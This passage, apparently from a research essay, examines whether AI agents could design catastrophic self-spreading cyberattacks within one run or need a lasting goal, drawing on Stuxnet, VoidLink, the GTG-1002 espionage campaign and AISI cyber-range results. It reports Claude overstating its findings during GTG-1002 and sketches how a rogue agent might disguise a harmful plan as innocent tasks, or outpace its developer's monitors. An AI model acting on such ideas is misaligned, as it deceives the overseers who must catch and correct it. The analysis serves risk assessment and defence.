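Lindsay and Kello debated the point in *A Cyber Disagreement* in 2014. Lindsay noted that the Bush administration had reportedly authorised $300 million for covert projects against Iran's nuclear programme, a sum that excluded the infrastructure, expertise and experience that American and Israeli agencies had already paid for. He also argued that the attackers' years of planning, and their restraint in damaging the centrifuges, suggest that they were quite worried about getting caught. Iran's defences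 were poor, with default passwords and known flaws left unpatched, but the attack could accomplish nothing without secrecy. Its planners therefore had to remember how much damage they could safely do as well as what they wanted to achieve. An agent that remembered the aim from run to run but forgot the limit could do too much damage and ruin the project.

The Hertie School's summary of a talk by Lindsay describes Stuxnet as part of a set of campaigns that unfolded over two decades. If that is right, the attackers' aims lasted even longer than the years Symantec traced in the code.

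In his book *No Shortcuts* (2022), Max Smeets, a researcher at ETH Zurich, explains why so many states struggle to build a cyber force. By his count, over 40 had publicly set up some kind of military cyber command. He divides what they need into people, exploits, tools, infrastructure and organisation, and puts people first. According to American University's review of the book, his reason is that a command can't conduct operations at all without talented people. These include programmers, strategists, lawyers, analysts who know the target country, and staff who register accounts and buy tools. The organisation's structure can help them by bringing knowledge and resources together, or it can hinder them.

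Smeets thinks commentators exaggerate the importance of zero-days. He quotes Rob Joyce, then head of the hacking unit at the US National Security Agency, as saying of large networks that "persistence and focus will get you in". Joyce comes about as close as any practitioner to stating premise 4, though he was talking about teams of people.

Smeets also distinguishes two kinds of infrastructure. Attackers use control infrastructure, such as the servers that send commands to infected machines, during an operation and generally discard it if the operation fails. Preparatory infrastructure includes testing facilities and maps of target networks, and attackers rarely throw it away. A state can fail, keep most of its preparation and try again. An agent without a lasting goal might have no reason to keep anything after a failure, even if it would help the next attempt.

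In Hear This Idea's podcast interview *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*, Smeets says that operations are hard when they have to achieve a specific effect at a specific time, but "quite easy" when they are untargeted and the attacker doesn't much care about the effect or the timing. He compares the easy kind to smashing the window of a parked car at night to grab a handbag, and the hard kind to taking the bag from one particular car while it is moving at two in the afternoon. Since a cascade may be as indiscriminate as Slammer was, his evidence about military operations supports premise 4 only if a catastrophe needs the hard kind of attack.

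### From an organisation's months to an agent's goal

Lindsay's study and Smeets's book are about human attackers, and some of what slows people down would not slow an agent. Lawyers have to approve a government's operation, but an agent acting without permission would not consult any. Some states train operators for six weeks and others for a year or more. Smeets points out in the Hear This Idea interview that a unit can lose its skills even if nobody leaves. A developer trains a model once, and every copy starts each run with the same skills. The months an organisation needs are therefore a poor estimate of the time an agent would need.

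The history also shows only that a long project needs something to preserve its aim, not that each worker, or each run of an agent, must want the outcome. A cyber command can preserve an aim without every employee holding it. The person who registers an account or tests a piece of code may not know what it is for. Even the person at the top can change. In the same interview, Smeets recounts that President Obama inherited the Stuxnet programme from President Bush and worried about its legality, yet the programme went on. Orders, budgets, files and a few planners were enough to keep it going.

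A defender of premise 4 can reply that the planners did want it. An agent working against its developer's wishes has no chain of command to reassign the work when one run stops pursuing the goal. It might leave notes, but a later run without the goal might read them as evidence of misconduct and report them. This reply is strong because a file can preserve a plan without giving its reader a reason to follow it, though its strength depends on how readily agents adopt instructions they find in their files.

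Carlsmith argues that if a catastrophe requires many AI systems to go rogue independently, one has to explain why they all do so within the same period, and that a long period gives people more time to correct one system before the next goes rogue. He is discussing separate AIs, but one could ask the same question about separate runs of one model. The coincidence would be less surprising for runs, since they may share the model's faults.

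### What should happen if the view is right

If a long design depends on a goal held across contexts, interrupting an agent that has no such goal should end the project. The next run would start on other work and leave the half-built attack unused in the files. If an agent instead behaved well in unrelated tasks but often continued a half-finished attack when it came across one, that would be good evidence against premise 4. Past state projects can't test this prediction, because states had lasting aims and we would expect their projects to survive interruptions.

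Dangerous preparation should also leave traces over a long period, such as accounts, servers, stored access and messages between runs. Past attackers did leave traces, but the victims of Stuxnet and NotPetya missed them until it was too late. Smeets notes in the Hear This Idea interview that even very large organisations sometimes don't fully know which of their own systems are online.

A developer that monitors its own agents, as Anthropic does, is better placed to notice preparation than those victims were, but it would have months to do so only if the agent took months to prepare. Smeets doesn't assume that the barriers facing human teams will last. When asked about AI in the interview, he said tentatively that a system able to write code for a software company could also write malware for an intelligence service. He thought that states with the right data and facilities for repeated testing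 could then operate on a scale that is impossible today.

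## The case that capable agents can do the design in one run

An agent that could design a cascade in one afternoon would need no lasting goal and no notes for later runs, and it wouldn't have to keep a half-built attack secret for six months. People who think capable agents can do this, or soon will, reject premise 3, the claim that so much work cannot fit in one run. They can agree that long projects fail without a lasting aim, but they deny that the project has to be long.

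Doing the design in one run would make it much easier to keep secret. An agent with a 10% chance of exposing its work in each run has a 90% chance of getting through one run undetected, but it is very unlikely to get through 30.

### Four routes to compression

An agent could shorten different parts of the design phase by writing code faster than people do, finding flaws when it needs them, starting from existing tools, and splitting the work among many copies of itself.

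Faster engineering shortens the kind of work that Symantec estimated for Stuxnet, but it would help least with an attack like that, because programming was a small share of the cost. WannaCry was released four weeks after the exploit it used was leaked. Its makers probably spent most of that time programming, so a faster programmer might have released it within days.

The makers of NotPetya and WannaCry used exploit code that had leaked from the NSA. An agent that could find vulnerabilities on demand would shorten the work of developing such code and would not have to wait for a leak. Patches would also disrupt its work less. If the agent could find a new flaw in a day, a patch that fixed the old one halfway through the project would delay it by a day instead of ending it.

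N-days are easier to work with than zero-days. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*, finding a zero-day requires searching a whole program, while finding an n-day mainly requires reading the old code, the new code and the maker's notes on what changed. An attacker who works quickly can also reach more victims. NotPetya and Slammer both came out months after a patch, which gave owners plenty of time to update. Far more machines would still be vulnerable to a worm released the day after a patch.

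Reusing existing parts saves engineering and some testing, because other people have already found out whether they work. NotPetya's makers did this, and an agent today has more parts to choose from. ARTEX, a free kit that lets language models carry out break-ins, appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026. By August, attackers were using it against targets including banks, hospitals and government bodies, according to an FBI alert described in Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*. Its developer said it was for authorised security testing and withdrew it on 8 October, but copies still circulate.

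Anthropic expects the scaffold to become what separates the most dangerous attackers from the rest. It cites a 2025 espionage campaign that stood out because an agent coordinated it. If that is right, a free kit may save an attacker the most important part of the work. But an agent that relies on one does less of the designing itself, so reusing kits weakens premise 1 as well as premise 3.

Running many agents side by side turns calendar time into a bill for computing. Suppose a project contains *W* months of work for one person, and *S* of those months have to happen in sequence because each step depends on the one before. With *n* agents, each working *k* times as fast as a person, the project takes

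*T* = (*S* + (*W* − *S*)/*n*) / *k*

Without *k*, this is a form of Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to calculate how much extra processors will help. The low end of Symantec's estimate is 30 months of work. Fifty agents working at human speed would finish that in 18 days if they could do everything at once. If a tenth of the work has to happen in sequence, they would need about three and a half months, and a thousand agents would still need three. Each agent would also have to work faster than a person to finish in days. At thirty times human speed, the fifty agents would need about three and a half days.

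Parallel agents therefore help most with searching, such as checking hundreds of programs for flaws, because no search has to wait for another, and least with work in which each step depends on the result of the last. Barnett and Gillen's argument that later steps in a hard project depend on what people learn from earlier ones is in effect a claim that *S* is large.

Running the agents also costs money. Google's threat analysts call the cost of leading models and computing power one of the main barriers for attackers, as quoted in Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). Some attackers avoid this cost by breaking into other people's cloud accounts. In the worst cases that Google's incident-response unit, Mandiant, handled in 2026, the fraudulent charges reached $1 million before anyone stopped them. An agent acting on its own would face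 the same cost, unless its developer or user was already paying for enough computing.

A lead agent can hand work to fifty helpers and collect the results within one run of its own, and only the lead agent has to know the overall aim. However, it has to send its helpers instructions, which a developer that monitors its agents could read.

### VoidLink

VoidLink, a toolkit for controlling computers after a break-in, is one of the best-documented cases of AI speeding up malware development. Researchers at the security company Check Point first took it for the work of a large organisation. VoidLink's developer had left a server open to the internet, and the files on it included a 20-week plan for three teams, dated 27 November 2025, and papers that presented the whole project as 30 weeks of engineering. But a test report dated 4 December, a week later, described a working program of more than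 88,000 lines. Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026) concludes that an AI model wrote almost all of it and that one person probably directed the model.

The 20 and 30 weeks were the AI model's own estimates, so they don't show that it did 30 weeks of work in one. No team of people worked to the plan, so there is no human time to compare with the week, and no experienced manager is known to have checked whether the schedule was realistic. The researchers thought the speed of development resembled the efforts of several professional teams. That judgement is useful, but they did not measure how long such teams would take.

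The developer also gave the model a file of design ideas and, it seems, a small existing codebase, which the model rewrote from end to end. The model first produced a plan and detailed coding rules, then built the program in sprints, short stages that each end with working code. When Check Point Research gave the same documents to a model using the same coding software, that model began to produce code that resembled the original. This suggests the method would work again, at least for someone who already has the plans.

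Working in sprints lets a developer test each stage by hand, revise the plan, or return to the last working version if the model gets the next stage wrong. According to the researchers, the developer handled testing, integration and changes to the plan. VoidLink therefore probably took many runs, with the developer carrying the goal from one to the next.

VoidLink was not a cascade either. The developer set up servers for sending it commands, which suggests that someone was meant to steer it. Check Point Research names no victims in its account of the development, so it is unclear whether anyone has used VoidLink in an attack.

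A defender of compression could reply that the person's part was small. If the model wrote the plan, the code and most of the tests, then another model could perhaps check the results and start the next sprint. That may be true, but checking is how someone notices that the project has gone wrong, and a mistake missed in the first sprint affects every later one. The leaked files do not establish how much the developer had to correct during that week, which would be important evidence about premise 3.

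### A lawful comparison

AI has also helped produce ordinary software at least as fast as VoidLink. In July 2026, one engineer used AI to port Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code. Porting a program means rewriting it for a different language or platform. The job covered 535,496 lines and took 11 days, or nearly 49,000 lines a day, almost four times VoidLink's average. However, the engineer set the goal and used about 50 workflows, so this was not one run either, and Bun is ordinary software.

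Porting a program is an unusually convenient job for an AI model because the old program already does what the new one has to do, so the engineer can check the new version against the old one. The designer of a new worm has no finished version to copy. WannaCry's makers were closer to having one, since they started with a working exploit and working ransomware and had to join them.

The length of a program is also a poor measure of the harm it can do. The whole Slammer worm would fit in three text messages. Writing large amounts of code was never the obstacle to making the fastest worms, so an AI's ability to write half a million lines in 11 days matters little for them. That ability would matter more for an attack as elaborate as Stuxnet, though its makers also had to learn how one particular plant worked.

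### A campaign in six hours

In the second quarter of 2026, an attacker apparently motivated by money used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and carry out a campaign that stole thousands of login credentials. It took less than six hours. According to Help Net Security's summary of Google's September report on AI in cyberattacks, the agents managed the search for vulnerable systems and solved problems as they arose, without human intervention.

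Of all these cases, this one comes closest to fitting in a single run, because one run could plausibly last six hours. But the attacker had done some of the work before the six hours began. In SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), the attacker breaks into an organisation's cloud systems and then assembles the agents. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* first says the agents also carried out the break-in, but then describes it as something the attacker did in order to deploy them. Both articles say the agents followed playbooks, files of instructions that the attacker had ready in advance. The six hours would not include any time the attacker had spent improving those files in earlier campaigns, even if that took a month.

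IBTimes UK's *Google Confirms AI Ran Cyberattack With Almost No Human Intervention* points out that a person chose the goal and wrote the prompt and the instructions. It contrasts the six hours with the weeks that skilled people once needed, but gives no source for the weeks. The campaign ended with stolen credentials, which do not spread by themselves. They might help someone enter a network and start a cascade there, much as access to M.E.Doc helped Sandworm, but an agent would still have to build the code that spreads.

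The FBI's figures for ARTEX also leave out the time its developer spent building the kit. Some intruders using it went from choosing a target to gaining administrator-level control in under three hours.

### From patch to attack with nobody involved

In September, Google said it had "not yet observed" attackers using fully autonomous pipelines against real targets. In November, it reported that its analysts had found something much closer on an exposed server, a system called exploit_agent that connected several language models. The system compared versions of popular web software from before and after a patch, worked out what the patch had fixed, wrote an attack and launched it.

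Google's short post *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* claims that the whole sequence ran without human involvement, though its headline is rather grand for a system of this kind. Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at Google, told Information Age that it was the first example her team had identified of language models automating the work from finding the flaw to gaining unauthorised access.

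Although exploit_agent ran around the clock, it was probably an ordinary program that started one short run after another. Each new patch started a new job, which it could finish without remembering the last one. The operator supplied the goal, and seems to have been particularly interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

The attacks were also not quite a cascade. The system did harm without a person steering each one, but nothing in the reports suggests that the websites it broke into went on to attack others. The operator could have stopped the attacks by switching off one system, which would not stop a worm.

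A separate attack in August better shows the new speed. Two flaws in a print-management system became public, and by the next day researchers had used AI to produce working attacks. The Hindustan Times reports a security firm's finding that by the fourth day someone was attacking hundreds of organisations, probably using AI to build the attack and choose targets. That is much faster than WannaCry's 28 days. But the Witty worm was released about a day after its flaw was disclosed in 2004, though its author may have known about the flaw in advance. So far, AI seems to be making Witty's pace more common without greatly exceeding it.

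The evidence on zero-days is thinner. In May 2026, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described the first zero-day exploit that the company believed criminals had developed with AI. The code included a severity rating that the model had apparently made up. The criminals planned to use the exploit on a large scale, but SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that their own mistakes probably interfered. The exploit worked only for someone who already had a valid login, which makes it a poor basis for a worm. The case shows that AI can help criminals find a zero-day, but not that they can get one whenever they need it.

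If attackers could already find zero-days on demand, we would expect to see many more. Google counted an average of 8 a month in 2025 and 11 a month in 2026, with 22 in August. The August figure may be the start of a steep rise or an unusual month.

John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, says in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* that attackers still mostly go after known, unfixed flaws, only much faster and on a larger scale. That is little reassurance, because Slammer, WannaCry and NotPetya all exploited flaws that already had patches. Craig Costello, a computer science professor at Queensland University of Technology, told Information Age that well-resourced states keep an edge in long, targeted operations. That edge matters less here, because a cascade does not have to be targeted.

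### Whether noise matters

Google says these tools "trade stealth for velocity". They generate traffic that defenders can spot, leave recognisable traces in their code, and mostly exploit simple flaws. Language models also invent details, sometimes including nonexistent targets. After a patch for the programming language PHP came out on 21 October, people posted hundreds of supposed exploits that did not work, most of them probably written with AI.

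This looks like a serious weakness, but a fast attacker can live with a good deal of noise. Suppose an agent makes one attempt after another. Each attempt has a probability *p* of succeeding and a probability *q* of getting the agent shut down, and otherwise the agent tries again. The chance that it succeeds before anyone stops it is

*p* / (*p* + *q*)

With both at 5%, the agent has an even chance of success. If defenders take a day to respond and the attack takes three hours, *q* is close to zero throughout the attack, so the agent could make 60 attempts, with about a 95% chance that at least one succeeds. The FBI similarly says that ARTEX may set off alarms but leaves defenders little time to organise a response.

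An agent that starts out under its developer's monitoring is in a worse position. The criminals in these cases used their own computers or ones they had broken into, where nobody was reading the agents' work as it happened. An automated monitor might stop a noisy agent within minutes, so *q* would be much higher. The cases are therefore better evidence of what an agent could do for a criminal than of what it could do against the wishes of the company running it.

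Vanderlee expects the wide reach of automated campaigns to make up for any drop in their success rate. Similarly, a worm whose exploit works on only 5% of the machines it tries will still grow at first if each infected machine tries more than 20 others. But many of the exploits people posted in October worked nowhere, and a worm built around one of them would not spread. An agent working alone would have to find that out by testing before release. Google Threat Intelligence Group has seen attackers use agents alongside deliberately vulnerable practice systems, apparently to make their exploits more reliable, so some of this testing can happen quickly and in private.

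### Speed and the single run

Compressing the design into one run requires speed, and the evidence for speed is good. With AI, one person can now write in a week a program that experts took for the work of a well-resourced organisation, and going from a published patch to a working attack can take a day or less. Premise 3 can no longer rest on the time human programmers needed. But an agent must also get from an aim to a finished cascade within that run, and every published duration here leaves out earlier work, whether a break-in, a set of playbooks or a finished kit.

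Some attackers also seem to expect their work to take more than one run. In May, Google described a group with suspected links to China that gave its agents a memory system to track a target's exposed systems. In September, it described a server set up to manage more than 23,800 stolen secrets, such as keys to cloud and AI services. The exposed files included knowledge documents for agents and a folder named "memory". These attackers may have found stored notes convenient without strictly needing them, but they would have had less use for the notes if a single run had been enough.

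The record is also skewed towards careless people. Analysts found exploit_agent and the server full of stolen secrets, and learned how VoidLink was made, because someone had left files open to the internet. A more careful attacker might already have done better undetected, and Check Point Research asks how many other advanced malware toolkits people have built with AI without leaving such traces.

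None of these attackers seems to have been trying to build a cascade. Thieves and spies want lasting access, and they would lose it if a worm wrecked the machines. The absence of an AI-built worm from these cases is therefore weak evidence that an agent could not build one. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reports Google's November forecast that sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks would emerge within three to six months. If the forecast is right, agents will do more of the work within their own runs, though the attacks could still be ordinary break-ins that spread no further.

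A person made some of the important decisions in every case. Cyber ranges can test agents without human help, but reports of real attacks usually cannot separate what the agent did from what its operator did for it. Reports on VoidLink cannot show what the model would have produced if the developer had typed the first prompt and left it to work alone for a week.

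## The case that the agent needs no lasting goal of its own

People who reject premise 4 accept that designing a catastrophic cascade may take months and that something has to keep the project directed at its goal, but they deny that it has to be the agent. It could be a human operator, a written plan, the program that assigns tasks, or a chain of people who each do one part. They can cite cases like VoidLink, whose developer had a written plan and carried the project from one sprint to the next, so the model that wrote the code needed information about only the current sprint.

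Others go further and question how much design a cascade needs. Software has sometimes spread or failed far beyond what its makers intended, so a catastrophe might begin with a small job and a mistake. They dispute premise 1, using older evidence.

### An espionage campaign split into small tasks

The best-documented case of agents working towards a goal that was not theirs is an espionage campaign by GTG-1002, Anthropic's name for a group that it believes the Chinese state backed. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used the company's programming agent, Claude Code, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins and estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical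 work.

A person gave the group's scaffold a target, and the scaffold divided the attack into small technical tasks for separate Claude agents. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and the operators claimed to work for security firms testing their clients' defences. The scaffold tracked each attack's progress, combined the results and determined when to start the next phase. Claude also kept files on what it had found, so work could resume after a break of a day or more and one operator could take over from another. Anthropic thinks the group later passed its access to other teams, so an attack may not have needed the same people throughout.

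These agents stayed coherent within a run, since some of their tasks took hours. The espionage campaign progressed even though they had been told they were helping with a security test. The operators supplied the goal of passing that test afresh in their prompts, and they could have given each agent a different story. This is a reply to a defender of premise 4 who might say that passing the test was a goal that lasted across runs.

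At least some of the agents probably suspected what they were doing. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude created a hidden account for later access, downloaded a database and sorted the contents by their value to an intelligence service, and it might well have guessed what the work was for. But an agent can guess an operator's purpose without sharing it, and nothing suggests that Claude would have continued if the operators had stopped asking.

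Anthropic estimates in its summary of the report that people intervened at perhaps four to six critical decision points per campaign. It uses "campaign" both for the whole operation and for the attack on a single target, so the total could be about five decisions or, with 30 targets, as many as 180. The operators decided when to start exploiting flaws, when to use stolen logins and which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and preparing an attack, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result. At that rate, one person could in principle supervise more than 20 agents at once.

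### How much the people did

The 80 to 90% figure appears to leave out the work of building the scaffold. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, says in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that people did this work and that it was the hardest step. He estimates that the campaign would have needed a team of about ten without AI, but says it was "not fully automatic or fully agentic".

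Outside experts doubt that the AI did even that much. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, calls the attack a hybrid under human direction. She finds the 90% figure hard to accept because it is difficult to chain complex phases together unless people check the results. Claude's results did need checking, since it frequently overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained logins that did not work. Dan Tentler, a security executive quoted in TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, can't see why attackers would get so much more cooperation from these models than anyone else does.

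Anthropic has also published little that would settle the matter. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report contained none of the technical traces other defenders could look for. Klein told CyberScoop that the company had shared the traces privately. Jen Easterly, former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, pointed out that outsiders still don't know how often people had to step in or how reliable Claude's work was.

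If the critics are right, GTG-1002 is less useful as an example of autonomous hacking, but it still shows a project in which people held the lasting goal. The doubts make it less relevant to premise 1, which concerns an agent that does most of the designing. The group relied overwhelmingly on free tools, people designed the system that combined them, and the result was espionage rather than anything that spread by itself.

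The usage logs show that the group mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and apparently stopped for a Chinese holiday. If premise 4 is right, interrupting agents that have no lasting goal should end their project. This project continued after every weekend because people came back to it on Monday, and without them it might have ended at the first weekend break.

If the operators nearly always accepted Claude's recommendations, a few lines of code could have accepted them instead and kept the campaign going without people. But if the operators often sent work back or changed direction, the campaign depended on people who knew what it was for. Anthropic has not published how often the operators accepted Claude's recommendations, sent work back or changed direction.

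### Capability and purpose in different places

A broader argument supports the same conclusion without relying on GTG-1002. Carlsmith's case for AI risk concerns systems that are highly capable, plan in pursuit of objectives, and understand what they could do with more power. A catastrophe might require all three without requiring that a single system have them all. A model with no aims beyond its current task could supply the capability, while a person supplied the planning and the understanding. That person would break the work into steps, make the choices that require a view of the whole project, hide it from anyone who might stop it, and run more copies of the model if it went well. Stuxnet already worked this way, since its makers did all the planning.

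Developers may build models that can do the work of a skilled attacker well before they build any with lasting goals. A person could then use such a model to cause a catastrophe, even though it lacked the goals that premise 4 requires.

Even if the model has no lasting goal, the person and the model together have everything on Carlsmith's list, so an agent with a lasting goal is still behind the catastrophe. But premise 4 requires the AI agent itself to have the goal, and defenders have to act differently when it doesn't. An audit of the model for hidden goals would find none, but the police can arrest the person and the provider can close the account. After Anthropic detected GTG-1002, it spent ten days mapping the operation and banning the accounts it identified.

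Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was so sustained. This gives some support to the view that design is a bottleneck, since a longer project gives monitors more to notice, whoever holds the goal. But by then the group had already broken into several organisations. It had also deliberately made the individual tasks look harmless, so monitors had to connect many of them to see the attack.

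Limited attention also restricts how many agents a human operator can direct, whereas an AI with its own goal could direct as many copies as it had the computing power to run. This is a real advantage for the AI, although GTG-1002 suggests that the human limit is fairly high.

### A student's worm

Robert Tappan Morris was a first-year graduate student at Cornell when he released a worm onto the internet on 2 November 1988. He had started writing it that October, according to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit's ruling on the appeal of his conviction. The programming therefore took less than five weeks, though he may have known about the flaws it exploited before then.

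Morris wanted the worm to spread widely without anyone noticing, so he meant it to take up very little of each computer's time. That would work only if copies did not pile up on the same machine. He underestimated how often the worm would reach computers that already had it, and copies accumulated until many machines slowed to a halt or crashed. In Computerwoche's *Where is Robert Morris now*, the internet security expert Bellovin says Morris "didn't do the arithmetic right on the exponential growth".

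That arithmetic is easy to get badly wrong. If the number of copies doubles every *d* hours, then after *t* hours a single copy has become

2^(*t*/*d*)

A worm that starts as one copy and doubles every two hours would have 64 copies after 12 hours, or 4,096 if it doubled every hour. Halving the doubling time squares the number of copies, so a designer who misjudges the rate by a factor of two can misjudge the result by a much larger factor. These figures are invented, and real growth slows as the worm runs out of new machines, but anyone who releases a program that copies itself faces the same problem.

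When Morris saw what was happening, he contacted a friend at Harvard, and they sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm, but the network was so clogged that it arrived too late. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) describes how the worm reached thousands of the roughly 60,000 computers on the internet and disrupted the network for days. Within 12 hours of the worm's discovery, researchers at Berkeley had worked out interim steps to stop it, but some sites did not receive the instructions because they had disconnected themselves for protection.

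Nobody is sure what Morris wanted. The Second Circuit took his aim to be showing how weak network security was. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Cornell Report Reviews Morris Computer Virus*, a Cornell commission rejected that explanation and suggested that he might have been too absorbed in the program to have had any explicit purpose. The commission was speculating, because he had declined to be interviewed. It accused him of "reckless disregard" for the consequences but thought he had not wanted to clog the computers. It also thought many students could have written the worm.

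Morris designed the worm to spread and to be hard to detect and remove, so his case does not refute the weaker claim that somebody has to design a cascade. But he did not design the harm, and he had no long-term plan that required it.

### A faulty update

Nobody at the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike was trying to make anything spread uncontrollably when it sent a routine update to Windows computers running its protective software on 19 July 2024. The update was meant to collect data on possible new attack techniques, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). It contained an error that the company's checks had missed, and computers that received the update crashed. CrowdStrike corrected the fault 78 minutes after releasing the update, based on times in its *Technical Details on Today’s Outage*.

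By then the update had affected an estimated 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). ABC News' *Crowdstrike blames update for letting bad data slip through* describes how the outage still grounded flights, took television channels off air and disrupted banks, hospitals and shops. Microsoft says the effects were so broad because organisations that run many critical services use CrowdStrike. The Morris worm may have hit as much as 10% of the internet at the time, but it disrupted everyday life far less because much less depended on those machines.

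The CrowdStrike outage was not quite a cascade, because crashed computers did not pass the fault to others, and no more machines received it after CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty update. Only the disruption spread further, through services that depended on the crashed machines. It was more like a supply-chain attack without an attacker. Sandworm had to break into M.E.Doc's systems before it could send anything to M.E.Doc's customers, whereas CrowdStrike already had its customers' permission to update their computers.

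An AI agent that maintains widely used software would be in a similar position. It could make CrowdStrike's mistake in an afternoon without any harmful goal. An agent that deliberately caused harm during a single run could do worse, because its operator would already have given it the access that an outside attacker spends weeks or months acquiring. How much planning a catastrophe requires therefore depends partly on where the agent is working.

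### Does human misuse tell us anything about an AI's goals?

A defender of premise 4 can dismiss GTG-1002 and VoidLink as misuse. We already know that spies and criminals have lasting goals. If the worry is an AI that causes a catastrophe against the wishes of everyone in charge of it, cases in which those people wanted the harm provide little evidence about it. The operators of GTG-1002 had to deceive Claude before it would start the work.

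This is a fair point about the evidence, but it implies that an agent can plan without holding the goal itself. Claude worked out many of the steps, but somebody else held the goal. Premise 4 must therefore be narrowed to the claim that the agent needs a lasting goal *unless something outside it holds one*. The conclusion then covers only catastrophes that an AI causes on its own. The outside goal need not be malicious, since OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they broke into Hugging Face.

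The defender can still repeat the earlier reply that, with no operator, a later run might ignore or report any plan it found. GTG-1002 weakens this reply, because the agents there followed instructions whose purpose had been disguised, and a purpose can be disguised in a file as well as in a prompt. Suppose an agent wants a harmful outcome during one run only, just long enough to write a list of innocent-looking tasks. It could leave the list for later runs, each of which would do its part in good faith.

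However, a list can't fully replace an operator, because it can't detect an invented result or choose a new target when somebody patches the old one. A design that takes months would probably run into both problems. Tests written in advance could catch some false results, and later runs could choose new targets. But choosing well would require context, and the more context the agent has in a run, the more easily it can recognise the plan. This method seems better suited to a project of a few days, with few surprises, than to one like Stuxnet.

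### Can an accident be bad enough?

Another objection to the cases without an attacker is that accidents are not selected for harm. An attacker looks for the rare failure that would kill people or could not be undone, while an accident is just as likely to land somewhere harmless. Morris's worm destroyed no data because he had not written it to. In eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?*, a programmer named Bostic says it could have been much worse if it had deleted everything on the machines it reached. Deleting data would have been an obvious addition for anyone who wanted to do damage.

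People usually repair accidents as well. The Cornell commission found that the worm had caused no irretrievable loss of work or data. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) reports that many systems were back within hours, and that ten days after the update the number of its Windows installations online was about 99% of what it had been before. Recovery is easier because whoever causes an accident normally wants it fixed. CrowdStrike withdrew its update and told customers how to recover, and Morris at least tried to warn people. An attacker might instead try to keep the damage going.

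The objection is very strong for irrecoverable loss and weaker for mass casualties, because people can die before the repairs are finished. Its strength also depends on how often large accidents happen. If there were one a year and one in a thousand were catastrophic, the average wait for a catastrophe would be a thousand years. If AI agents made large accidents 50 times as common, the wait would be 20 years. Nobody knows how often large accidents happen or what share would be catastrophic, and the two accidents described here, 36 years apart, are far too few to estimate either number.

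Some cases fall between a plan and an accident. NotPetya's makers meant to do harm but probably did not plan most of the damage it did outside Ukraine. An agent might similarly write a self-copying program for a limited purpose, such as getting past an obstacle or installing an urgent fix on every machine in a company, and misjudge how far it would spread. The agent would still have to design the part that spreads, which took Morris less than five weeks, but it would not need to want a catastrophe, even during a single run.

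Cyberattacks that have spread further than planned have so far caused disruption rather than mass casualties. To cause mass casualties, an accidental spread would have to hit systems on which many lives depend and keep them down for longer than hospitals or water companies could manage without them.

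## How much attack work agents finish in one run

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has built cyber ranges where agents work without human help. Its results are the best direct evidence on premise 3, the claim that months of design work do not fit in one run.

### A 20-hour attack on a small company

One of these ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, from initial reconnaissance to full control of the network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The steps form a chain, so an agent that loses track halfway doesn't finish. The range therefore tests coherence within a run as well as hacking skill.

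In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, as reported in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

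Ten attempts are too few to say much about the improvement from three to six. A model with an even chance of finishing each attempt would succeed three times or fewer in about one in six sets of ten, and six times or more in about three in eight. But the newer version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The earlier version got stuck on the ordinary computers it had to get through first, so its failure there is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

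An agent needs to be very consistent to finish a long chain. Suppose all the steps are equally hard and a failure at any of them ends the attempt. An agent with a chance *s* of getting past each step then finishes The Last Ones with probability

*s*³²

An agent needs an *s* of about 96.3% to finish three times in ten, and about 98.4% to finish six times in ten. At 98.4%, it would finish a chain ten times as long less than once in a hundred attempts. These figures are only an illustration, because real steps differ in difficulty and an agent can often retry one. Still, they suggest that success at 20 hours of work is weak evidence of success at 200.

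When an agent stalls, the cause is often unclear. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that the agent may lack the skill for that step or the ability to keep planning over a long attack. Only a planning failure would support the idea that agents can't finish long projects in a single run. An agent that lacks one skill might get past the step with a better tool.

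Both ranges are also much easier to attack than a well-run company's network. The agent starts with access to the network, the designers have planted a route through it, and nobody responds to the alarms the agent sets off. The agent also doesn't have to build anything that spreads. The May results therefore show that an agent can sometimes do about half a week of an expert's work in one run, on a small network that nobody is defending.

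### What a larger budget buys

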